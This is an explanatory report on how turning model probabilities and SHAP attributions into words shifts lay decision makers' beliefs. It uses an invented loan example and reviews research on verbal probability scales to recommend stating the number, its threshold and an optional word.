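# How Putting Model Numbers into Words Changes What Lay Decision Makers Believe

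## Model numbers, the sentences made from them, and how to measure the difference

Many AI systems give their results as numbers. A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default on a loan, and a hospital model estimates the risk that a patient will develop a disease. Software that explains such models adds more numbers, usually one for each input. Some researchers also try to put a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that encode its internal state, into words. People who act on model results often get sentences instead of numbers, and language models increasingly write those sentences. *Verbalization* means turning a model's numeric output into ordinary-language text. Many of its readers are *lay decision makers*, such as loan officers, patients and caseworkers, who must act on model evidence without training in statistics or machine learning. Their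 beliefs after reading may differ from what the numbers support, and researchers can measure the difference.

Model output is put into words mainly because most people cannot use it in raw form. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that a loan applicant can't be expected to know what a contribution of +0.135 means. Experts have a milder version of this problem. Those who tried *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for exploring model explanations, could see which inputs mattered but found it harder to see why the model had made a particular prediction. They suggested adding a written summary beside the charts for users without a background in the field. The risk-review screen in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) already shows analysts some text with the numbers. It displays a score, a bar chart of what drove it, and short written "reason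 codes" derived from the chart.

The law also requires reasons for some decisions. In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons, and official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the creditor can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". In the EU, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" for people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerned an Austrian customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the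 European Union held that handing over an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Under rules summarized in the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), which apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention when a creditor assesses them automatically, so someone on the lender's side will also have to make sense of the model.

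### An invented loan application

In this invented example, a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses the loan if the estimate is 0.50 or higher.

| Model output for one applicant | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline (the model's average prediction) | 0.30 |
| Loan length | +0.18 |
| Low account balance | +0.12 |
| Good credit history | −0.07 |
| All other features | +0.05 |
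| **Predicted probability of default** | **0.58** |
| Refusal threshold | 0.50 |
| Range across retrained models | 0.45 to 0.70 |

Real cases look much like this. Van den Bulck and colleagues print part of a refusal letter that a language model wrote for an applicant in a German credit dataset. The letter states a 70% risk, attributes it to a 48-month loan and the state of the checking account, and adds that the applicant's credit history helped.

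### Probability, calibration and range

The applicant will either default or repay, so no later event can show that 0.58 was the right number for this one person. Only a set of predictions can be right or wrong in that way. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur: among all applicants to whom the model assigns 0.58, about 58 in 100 should default. In symbols, for every probability $\pi$ that the model assigns,

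$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = \pi) = \pi,$$

where $Y = 1$ means default and $\hat{p}$ is the prediction. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) has a broader version, in which the predictions for a given set of events should add up to the number of events that occur.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes average calibration, where the mean prediction equals the overall event rate, from the stricter requirement of calibration at every level of prediction. A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose the bank's model gave half its applicants 0.10 and the other half 0.50, while 30% of each half defaulted. The mean prediction would match the overall default rate, but the model would understate the risk for the first half and overstate it for the second.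 Calibration is also separate from the ability to rank cases, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) stresses for medical risks. A model may sort patients from low to high risk very well and still give them the wrong percentages. A writer who faithfully reports a miscalibrated 58% therefore passes the model's error on to the reader.

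The 0.58 already expresses uncertainty about what the applicant will do. The range of 0.45 to 0.70 expresses uncertainty about the estimate itself, by showing how much 0.58 would have changed if the training data had been slightly different. To get such a range, a statistician draws many new training sets at random from the original one, refits the model on each, and records each refitted model's prediction for the same person. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* calls the result a "stability interval" rather than a "confidence interval", because the second term implies that a true value probably lies inside, and a single person's "true" risk is hard to pin down. The range therefore doesn't support a sentence such as "the real risk is between 45% and 70%".

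Whether the range crosses a threshold can matter more than its width. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, 95% of the refitted predictions for a child with a predicted risk of 0.20 lay between 0.10 and 0.30. The cut-off for high risk was 0.08, so the whole range was high risk. The loan range, by contrast, straddles 0.50, so some versions of the bank's model would have approved this applicant.

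How often this happens is less clear. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, reports that models with similar overall performance gave highly varying predictions for the same individuals. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models agreed about individual prisoners considerably more than worst-case theory suggests. Both findings can be true, because a probability can vary considerably without crossing a cut-off. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, most clinical models supply only a single estimate, so the writer often has no range to report.

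### Feature attributions and SHAP

A *feature* is one input to the model, such as loan length, and a *feature attribution* is a number saying how much that input moved the prediction up or down from a baseline. The most widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Its best-known property is additivity (Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy"). The contributions and the baseline sum exactly to the prediction:

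$$0.30 + 0.18 + 0.12 - 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.58.$$

The baseline is what the model would predict on average if it knew none of the applicant's features. SHAP then reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. The trouble is that the change depends on the order. Imagine for a moment that the model uses only loan length and account balance. Knowing the length alone raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.42, knowing the balance alone raises it to 0.36, and knowing both raises it to 0.60. Loan length adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.18. The balance adds 0.06 or 0.18, which averages to 0.12. With more features the method averages over every possible order:

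$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a group already revealed, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction given that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The contributions in this sum depend on choices about how to calculate them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Someone has to pick the baseline, and a bank that compared this applicant with approved customers instead of all applicants would get different contributions. Someone also has to decide how the software fills in a feature it treats as unknown. It can use values from other applicants at random, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the features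 already revealed. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. An attribution is also not a causal effect. The +0.18 does not mean that a shorter loan would cut the risk by 18 points, so a SHAP value does not provide the what-if information that the Court of Justice had in mind.

### Two accurate texts

Here are two invented descriptions of the loan case.

> This applicant is more likely than not to default. The model's estimate is almost twice its average and above the limit for refusal, mainly because the loan is long and the account balance is low.

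> The model's estimate for this applicant is eight percentage points above the limit for refusal, and some retrained versions of the model put it below the limit. A good credit history counted in the applicant's favour.

Every statement in both texts agrees with the table, but a loan officer who reads the first will probably refuse and move on, while one who reads the second may well want another look at the file. The first text compares 0.58 with an average of 0.30, which makes it look large, and the second compares it with a limit of 0.50, which makes it look marginal. Each also omits features that the other mentions. Readers assume that a writer has included whatever matters, so someone who sees only the first text may suppose that nothing counted in the applicant's favor and that the estimate was firm. Checking each sentence for truth will not catch this mistake, because it comes from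 the choice of which facts to include.

Readers can draw false conclusions from an explanation even when nobody has slanted what it includes. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people faithful explanations of simple, transparent models and asked them to judge statements about information the explanations contained and information they did not. Feature importance was among the easiest formats to understand but also among the most misleading. Participants readily read into it things it did not specify, and those who did so were more confident than those who saw its limits. The experiment covered several explanation formats and did not test prose narratives, but it shows that an explanation can mislead even when it is correct and easy to follow.

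### Four measures of distortion

The *belief shift* is $r - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability, here 0.58, and $r$ is the probability a reader gives after reading the text. If three readers of the first loan text answered 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, their average would be 0.75 and the average shift would be +0.17. A reader who knows the applicant may have good reason to give a number other than 0.58, so an experimenter has to either exclude such knowledge or ask readers what they think the model's estimate is. The belief shift compares readers' answers with the model's estimate, not with the true probability of default. If the model is badly calibrated, a text can therefore produce no shift and still leave every reader wrong about defaults.

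*Spread* is the disagreement among readers about the number a text conveys, for instance the standard deviation of their answers (about 0.15 for these three). An average can hide it completely. Answers of 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78 have an average shift of zero, yet two of the three readers are 20 points out and one of them would approve the loan. The two quantities fit together exactly:

$$\text{average of } (r-p)^2 = (\text{average shift})^2 + (\text{spread})^2.$$

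They need different remedies, though. An editor can tone down a text that makes everyone too pessimistic, but that won't help when readers err in opposite directions.

A text can also change how confident readers feel, and often it should. Learning that the range crosses the threshold, for example, is a good reason to be less certain about a refusal. The change is *unearned* when nothing in the evidence justifies it, and one sign of this is that confidence rises while accuracy doesn't. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found this pattern with energy forecasts, using language models in place of lay readers. The models had to guess how large each forecast's error was. With only the forecast and its inputs, they were right 36% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.33 out of 5. When they also had SHAP values, error statistics and a written explanation,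 their confidence rose to 3.92, but their accuracy, at 39%, showed no reliable gain. Most of the rise in confidence came from the added numbers, which brought it to 3.81 without any explanation. In a separate experiment, Lukassen and colleagues tested placebo explanations, which were fluent but had no useful bearing on the case. They attributed the prose's effect on confidence to its presence rather than its content. Human readers may react differently than the models did.

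*Unsupported claims* are statements in the text that go beyond the numbers. "Long loans are risky because people's circumstances change" gives a reason that isn't in the loan table, and "a shorter loan would have been approved" predicts the result of a calculation nobody has run. This is the only one of the four measures that doesn't require testing readers, because a checker can compare the text with the record before anyone acts on it. Language models make such errors when they write up attributions. But both loan texts above would pass this check and still leave readers with different beliefs.

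### Numbers as a standard of comparison

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) gives good reason not to treat readers who see the raw figures as an undistorted baseline. Most of its 316 online participants knew little about AI. About half studied SHAP charts for applications to raise a credit card limit, and the others studied a different kind of chart. They then answered ten questions, six of which had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the SHAP chart and a brief note got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognized only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. In earlier interviews, four of nine participants had treated a feature's contribution as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. One said of three negative features that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

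Written explanations corrected some of this. Another group with SHAP charts could question a chatbot, which explained what the chart could not show and then offered a different explanation that answered the question. On a later test without the chatbot, this group recognized 65.7% of the unanswerable questions and got 80.4% of the answerable ones right. Across both kinds of chart, people with this chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people with a chart alone, so extra time and attention may account for part of the gain. Even so, people who read a text may end up with beliefs that differ from the model's numbers but are closer to them than if they had seen the numbers alone. Experimenters can find this out only by including a group that gets the numbers without the text.

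## Choosing between words, numbers and both for a probability

Anyone who writes up the loan case has to decide whether to give 0.58 as "58%", as "likely", or as both. Intelligence analysts faced the same problem decades before banks used machine learning. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate and later ran the CIA office that produced such documents, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. A State Department official told Kent that he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant by it. One had meant odds of 80 to 20 in favor, another 20 to 80, and the rest were somewhere in between.

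In a 1964 essay Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Several institutions have since built scales on this principle. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which has seven phrases:

| ICD 203 phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
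| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% |

Other institutions use different ranges for the same words. The applicant's 58% chance of default is "likely" under ICD 203, but NATO analysts keep that word for 60% and above, and would call 58% an "even chance". Authors at the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, use "likely" only above 66%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that the IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything that IPCC authors also call "very likely", but a reader could easily assume that it stops at 90%.

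The European Commission's 1998 scale for drug leaflets covers much smaller probabilities. A "very common" side effect occurs in at least 10% of patients, a "common" one in 1 to 10%, an "uncommon" one in 0.1 to 1%, a "rare" one in 0.01 to 0.1%, and a "very rare" one in less than 0.01%.

### How lay readers decode the words

A scale fixes what the writer means, but most readers have never seen it. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of lay people, which between them covered 145 terms. For the terms with enough data they pooled the numbers that people assigned. Some of the results:

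| Term | Pooled average | Averages of different samples | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

Individual answers overlap so much that a writer can't count on every patient to see a "common" side effect as more likely than a "rare" one, as Andreadis and colleagues note. The averages are also far from the Commission's drug-label scale. Readers put "rare" at about 10%, at least a hundred times the intended probability. In two large studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of interpretations fell outside the official range.

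Surveys of this kind show that people misread words, but they can't show whether those people would have done better with numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomized trials that tested this. Participants read short drug leaflets that differed only in whether they gave the frequency of side effects in words or numbers. The groups that read words gave higher estimates, by about 32 percentage points for "very common" side effects, 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare".

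These shifts are large, but much of their size comes from the drug-label scale, which uses "common" for things that happen to between 1 and 10% of patients. Most people use the word for something closer to an even chance. A writer who picked a word that suited the probability would presumably mislead readers less. But there may be no suitable word for a very low probability, such as a model's estimate of 0.2%. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients interpreted even the lowest-rated terms, "rarely" and "almost never", as 7.5% and 9.9% on average.

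The trials are also narrow in scope, since two British research groups ran all of them and nearly all the participants were imagining an illness. A larger project called Making Numbers Meaningful has since reviewed the whole field of research on health numbers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports moderate to strong evidence that verbal terms change how large a probability seems, but no evidence of that strength that they change what people do or intend to do. *Part 1* of the same review (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) has 218 findings on whether readers can find, remember, compare or calculate with a probability, but only six of them compare words with numbers. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) nevertheless lists avoiding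 verbal terms among the recommendations with strong support, because such terms inflate readers' perceptions. The evidence against words is therefore strong for what people believe just after reading, but much weaker for what they remember or do later.

Readers outside medicine disagree about the words too. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, surveyed users of Scotland's avalanche forecasts. On average they took "likely" to mean 59.4% and "very likely" to mean 79.4%, but answers for each phrase ranged from below 10% to 100%. Part of the variation came from how the question was asked. People asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche gave lower figures than people asked for a percentage or a degree of certainty, and 59.4% is an average over all three versions.

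Ebert and colleagues also asked 19 of the 24 professionals who write the Scottish forecasts the "out of 100 slopes" version of the question. Their average for "likely" was 47.6, close to the public's 49.8. But one forecaster took "likely" to mean 8 slopes in 100, and another took it to mean 64. Forecasters and hillgoers therefore agree on average, but a particular forecaster and hillgoer may be very far apart. Training the forecasters would not obviously solve the problem, since these forecasters had years of it.

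### One word for 0.58 and 0.78

Suppose the bank adopts ICD 203 for its reports. Applicants with default probabilities of 0.56 and 0.79 will both be described as "likely" to default, despite the 23-point gap between them. An applicant with 0.54, only two points below the first, will be described as having a "roughly even chance" of defaulting. All three applicants are above the bank's limit of 0.50, although a loan officer might not guess that from "roughly even chance".

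If the loan officer reads "likely" the way the average avalanche respondent did, the belief shifts for applicants at 0.58 and 0.78 are

$$0.594 - 0.58 = +0.014 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.594 - 0.78 = -0.186.$$

The word works almost perfectly for one applicant and makes the other look nearly 19 points safer than the model's estimate. Loan officers are not Scottish mountaineers, of course, and other groups read "likely" as a higher number:

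| Readers | Average for "likely" | Shift at 0.58 | Shift at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche forecast users (Ebert and colleagues) | 59.4% | +1.4 points | −18.6 points |
| Lay readers on health (Andreadis and colleagues) | 71.9% | +13.9 points | −6.1 points |
| Lay readers of intelligence reports (Wintle and colleagues) | 73% | +15 points | −5 points |

With health readers, the problem moves to the other applicant, who looks 14 points riskier than the model estimated. The problem remains whoever the readers are, because they see one word for two probabilities that are 20 points apart. The two shifts therefore always differ by 20 points, and at least one must be 10 points or more. By the same reasoning, if a word covers a band 25 points wide, as "likely" does in ICD 203, the average error must be at least 12.5 points for a case at one edge or the other. This holds even if every reader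 agrees on what the word means.

Such an error changes the decision only when the threshold falls between the model's probability and the reader's. At the bank's limit of 0.50, the average avalanche respondent would refuse both applicants, as the model would. If the limit were 0.70, the model's 0.78 would still mean refusal, but the reader's 0.594 would mean approval. The two would disagree in the same way at any limit above 0.594 and up to 0.78. An applicant at 0.81 would be labelled "very likely", which these readers put at 0.794. Three more percentage points of model risk would therefore add 20 points to the reader's estimate, and the reader would refuse at the 0.70 limit.

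Averages understate how often readers will misjudge which side of a limit a probability falls on. Of the avalanche respondents who answered in percentages, 18% put "likely" at 50% or less. If loan officers interpret the word similarly, then even with the limit at 0.50, almost one in five would think that an applicant described as "likely to default" was at or below it.

### Putting the scale in front of the reader

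An institution that wants to keep its phrases can at least show readers what they mean. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. They then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report writers had in mind. One group saw only the phrases. A second could click a link to the full ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range in a pop-up, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

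The main measure was overlap, which is the width of the range that the reader's interpretation and the official band share, divided by the width of the range they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official band is 5 to 20%, the two share 10 percentage points out of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

| How readers could see the scale | Average overlap | Best estimate inside the band |
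|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little because most people ignored them. Only 47% of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight sentences. Among people who used the link or pop-up at least once, the overlap rose to 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-up, well below the overlap with brackets. A glossary at the back of a model report, or a definition behind a link, is unlikely to do better.

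The overlap score wrongly penalizes readers for being precise. A person who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75% is entirely inside the official range of 55 to 80% but scores only 60%. To correct this, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analyzed the same answers with a measure that gives such a person full marks. Scores rose in every group, but readers shown the brackets still scored higher.

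None of the four groups saw a number without a word, so the experiment can't show whether the word had any effect. A later experiment with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States included such a group. Participants looked at NATO's scale and then read a forecast about civilians caught in a crisis, which gave its probability as a word, a numeric range, or both. Among those who had seen the scale with its numbers, 40% of the people who got only the word made a best estimate inside the official band. The figure was 69% both for those who got only the range and for those who got the range and the word, so adding the word to the range made no measurable difference.

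The people who got only words did badly, even though they had looked at the scale moments earlier. Their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both around 50%. More than a third of them answered between 49% and 51%, and some of those may have meant "don't know".

The brackets in these experiments contained the range that defines the word. A writer with a model's output can improve on this by giving the model's estimate instead. "Likely (55–80%)" describes the applicants at 0.58 and 0.78 in the same way, and a loan officer might well mistake the range for the model's uncertainty about the applicant.

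### When readers decode the word correctly and still act differently

The harm from words described so far comes from mistranslation. If that were the only problem, a reader who correctly took "likely" to mean 75% should behave like one who read "75%". Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested this in *Words or Numbers?*. They had 200 people in the UK draw lottery tickets, each of which paid 200 pence if it won. Some saw the chance of winning as a number and others as an IPCC phrase. Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer made a random offer, and the ticket sold for the offered amount if the offer exceeded that price. It was in participants' interest to name their true price, because a higher one could lose them an offer they would have accepted and a lower one could make them sell for less than they thought the ticket was worth.

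A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth 150 pence on average. People who saw "75%" asked for 154 pence, and people who saw "likely" asked for 140. Bodenberger and Thommes then kept only those readers of "likely" who had translated it as 75 to 80%, and weighted the groups to make them similar in age and gender. In this comparison, people who saw "likely" still asked for about 23 pence less than people who saw "75%", and people who saw "about as likely as not" asked for about 14 pence less than people who saw "50%". The phrases for 1%, 25% and 99% made no reliable difference.

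Their explanation is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to pay less for a gamble when its odds are unclear. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% still doesn't know that the writer meant 75%. If this is right, a test of belief shift would miss the effect, because the reader's number matches the model's and only the decision differs. A loan officer might value a loan to someone "likely to repay" less than a loan to someone with a "75% chance of repaying", even if they estimate the same probability for both.

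The result needs a larger replication. Only 51 people saw numbers, and before the matching the differences were significant only at the lenient 10% level. The readers of "likely" who translated it as intended may also differ from the rest in ways that age and gender don't capture. The result fits with a finding from the drug trials, where people who read numbers said they were more willing to take the medicine, by as much as 1.45 points on a six-point scale. But the readers of words in those trials also believed that side effects were far more frequent, which could by itself explain why they were less willing.

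### Why writers prefer words anyway

Most research finds that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another study, family doctors used numbers or graphics to explain heart risk in 27% of visits. Yet in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority of patients preferred numbers, either alone or with words. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviewers rate the research on patients' preferences as weak, but it does not support avoiding numbers on the grounds that patients dislike them.

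Words come more naturally than numbers in speech and prose, and they spare anxious readers the arithmetic. These advantages matter most when someone has to come up with the number, as Kent's analysts did. A credit model has already produced one, so leaving it out saves the writer almost no work. Verbal scales also do little for readers who are bad with numbers. Among the people Wintle and colleagues gave the ICD 203 ranges, those with weaker number skills had interpretations that matched the scale less closely.

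A writer with a shaky estimate can give a range, which shows readers how imprecise the estimate is. The more serious argument for words is that they also convey imprecision. An analyst with little more than a hunch may prefer "likely" because "70%" seems more precise than her knowledge justifies. But "likely" doesn't show how imprecise the estimate is. Retrained versions of the bank's model gave the applicant probabilities anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70, and nobody could recover that range from "likely" or from ICD 203's band for it.

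Vagueness also protects the writer, because a forecaster who wrote "likely" is hard to prove wrong, and it is useful for persuasion. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, paired 500 senders, who knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, with 500 people who had to guess it. Each sender wrote one message with a number and one with a word from a list, then said which they would rather send. When senders earned more for accurate guesses, only 14% preferred the word. When they earned more for pushing the guess up or down, the share rose by 25 percentage points. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which academic researchers described study results to government policymakers. When the researchers had no reason to persuade, 13% chose words, and the share rose by 29 points when they did.

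Thaler and colleagues think that words let people mislead without clearly lying. Most senders were reluctant to report 66% when the truth was 57%, but "probable" could pass as a fair description of 57% even if the receiver took it to mean a higher figure. Senders who favored words also slanted them more than they slanted their numbers. The slanting influenced receivers, whose guesses were almost 23 points higher when the sender gained from a high guess than from a low one. Receivers who knew about the incentive did not correct for it enough.

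About six in seven of these senders chose the number when they had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, which complicates the idea that senders simply prefer words. An overseer who gets a risk report full of "probable" and "unlikely" from the company that sells the model therefore has some reason to ask for the figures behind them.

### The trouble with bare numbers

Numbers reduce the belief shift but don't remove it. In the drug trials, the groups that saw the actual frequency overestimated it by 2 to 20 points on average, while the groups that read words were off by 3 to 54 points. Depending on the study, only 9% to 50% of the people who saw the number gave the correct figure when asked. One possible reason is that patients think their own risk is above average, which changing the format would not fix.

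People may also trust numbers more than they should. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose head, Barnes, introduced figures such as "very unlikely (1/10)" between 2004 and 2011. His analysts at first resisted the figures, especially percentages, because readers might think they had been scientifically calculated or measured. The analysts got used to them, and Barnes reported that the numbers made everyone pay closer attention to the judgments. The worry is stronger for model reports, because software really did calculate the 58%, and the figure looks just as authoritative when the model is badly calibrated. Lukassen and colleagues found similar unearned confidence in language models that were given extra numbers. Studies of words and numbers rarely measure how far lay people's trust in a model's figure exceeds what its accuracy warrants, which is a separate question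 from whether they decode the figure correctly.

A correct number can also fail to convey that a risk is serious. Ebert and colleagues estimate that on a day of "high" avalanche danger, the chance of setting off an avalanche on a particular slope is around 10 to 20%. That is "unlikely" on any standard scale, but it would be reckless to tell a skier so. They doubt that realistic percentages would work either, because people might decide that the risk was small enough to ignore. They suggest relative statements instead, for example that the probability is ten times higher than yesterday. However, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues find strong evidence for avoiding relative risks because they exaggerate. "Ten times higher" could describe a rise from 1% to 10% or from 0.001% to 0.01%, so it is safer to give both probabilities.

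### A rule for writing a model's probability

For an ordinary model estimate, the evidence supports putting the number in the sentence as a whole percentage, with any word after it, and stating the threshold next to it. For the loan applicant this gives:

> The model estimates a 58% chance that this applicant will default (likely). The bank refuses loans at 50% or above.

Including the number in the sentence is the best-supported part of this advice. The randomized drug trials and both experiments with intelligence forecasts support it, and the evidence is consistent across health and security topics and several ways of scoring the answers.

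There is also good evidence for writing the probability as a whole percentage. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviewers found strong evidence that people see a probability as larger when it is written as "1 in X" than when it is written as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100". Percentages and such rates have about the same effect. In a large study that the reviewers rate as highly credible, people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. Very small probabilities are an exception, since 0.2% would round to 0%.

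There is much less evidence for the advice on word order. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came first, with or without the number after it, people were more likely to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first and the word second, answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. Readers seem to give most weight to whatever comes first, but the experiment tested only one word and one probability.

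Adding a word to the number is optional. It did not improve agreement in the experiment with NATO's scale, and Büchter and colleagues saw hints, from a single trial, that a drug-label term can undo some of the benefit of the number beside it. However, in the samples where patients could choose a combination of words and numbers, between 18% and 54% did so. A writer who includes a word should at least check that its everyday meaning fits the number, because a phrase can suggest more than a probability. For example, "likely" fits 58%, but "common" does not fit 5%, even though the official drug-label scale pairs them.

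The format includes the threshold because, in the loan case, the same error is harmless at one limit and reverses the decision at another. None of these experiments tested the effect of adding the threshold. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues also rate the evidence for putting health numbers in context as weaker than the evidence against verbal terms, so a bank that adopts the format should test the threshold on its own loan officers.

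## What a probability phrase suggests beyond its number

Two phrases can lead to opposite decisions even when readers attach the same number to both. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) described a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all participants who read that there was "some possibility" that it would help advised her to try it, but only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help did so. Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%. In a third group, which saw only numbers, 58% favored the treatment.

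Ambiguity aversion, which may explain why people undervalued the "likely" lottery tickets, doesn't explain this result, because both phrases are vague.

### Directionality

Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, attributes the difference to *directionality*, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an outcome happening (a positive phrase) or not happening (a negative phrase). "Some possibility", "a chance" and "likely" are positive, while "uncertain", "doubtful" and "unlikely" are negative. A positive phrase can describe a bad outcome, as in "a high risk of default".

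A positive phrase does not always convey a higher probability than a negative one. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, recalls an early demonstration with two invented forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". About two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster meant the higher probability. He then told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds of this group chose the first, although a forecaster who gives an event a higher probability deserves more credit when it happens.

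The usual test for directionality is to add "because" to the sentence and ask people to finish it. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 481 UK residents a flood forecast and asked them to choose between a reason for a flood (the area is close to the river) and a reason against one (it is far from the river). When the forecast called a flood "unlikely", 97% chose the reason against. When it said there was "a small possibility" of a flood, only 20% did. Yet people gave "unlikely" a slightly higher average probability (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%).

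Numbers have a direction too, though a weaker one. "A 30% chance of rain" mentions only rain, and readers must work out the 70% chance of a dry day themselves. In another of Juanchich and colleagues' experiments, 79% of people thought that "a 10–33% probability" of 3°C of warming drew attention to the warming happening, but only 34% thought that "unlikely", the official term for that range, did. The direction of low numbers is less clear than that of words, however. When Teigen and Brun asked people to complete "a 30% chance of success, because…", people gave reasons for success only about half the time.

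### Implied recommendations and the forecaster's credibility

Marianne's advisers apparently took "some possibility" as encouragement and "quite uncertain" as a warning. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, measured such implied advice directly. They asked 601 people in Canada and the United States to imagine a financial advisor telling them that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance" of doing so. The advisor never said whether to buy the stock. Participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed the probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation.

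People who read "unlikely" found the recommendation clearer than the probability, while people who read a number found the opposite. "Unlikely" also conveyed a clearer recommendation than "about a 25% chance", by 0.64 standard deviations. For the high forecasts, the word and the number conveyed the recommendation equally clearly, presumably because "likely" and "a 75% chance" both suggest that the stock will rise.

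People who read "unlikely" translated it as 48% on average. Some may have answered near 50% because they didn't know, as in the experiment with NATO's scale. But if they had relied on these estimates, they should have seen a weaker case against buying than the people who read 25%.

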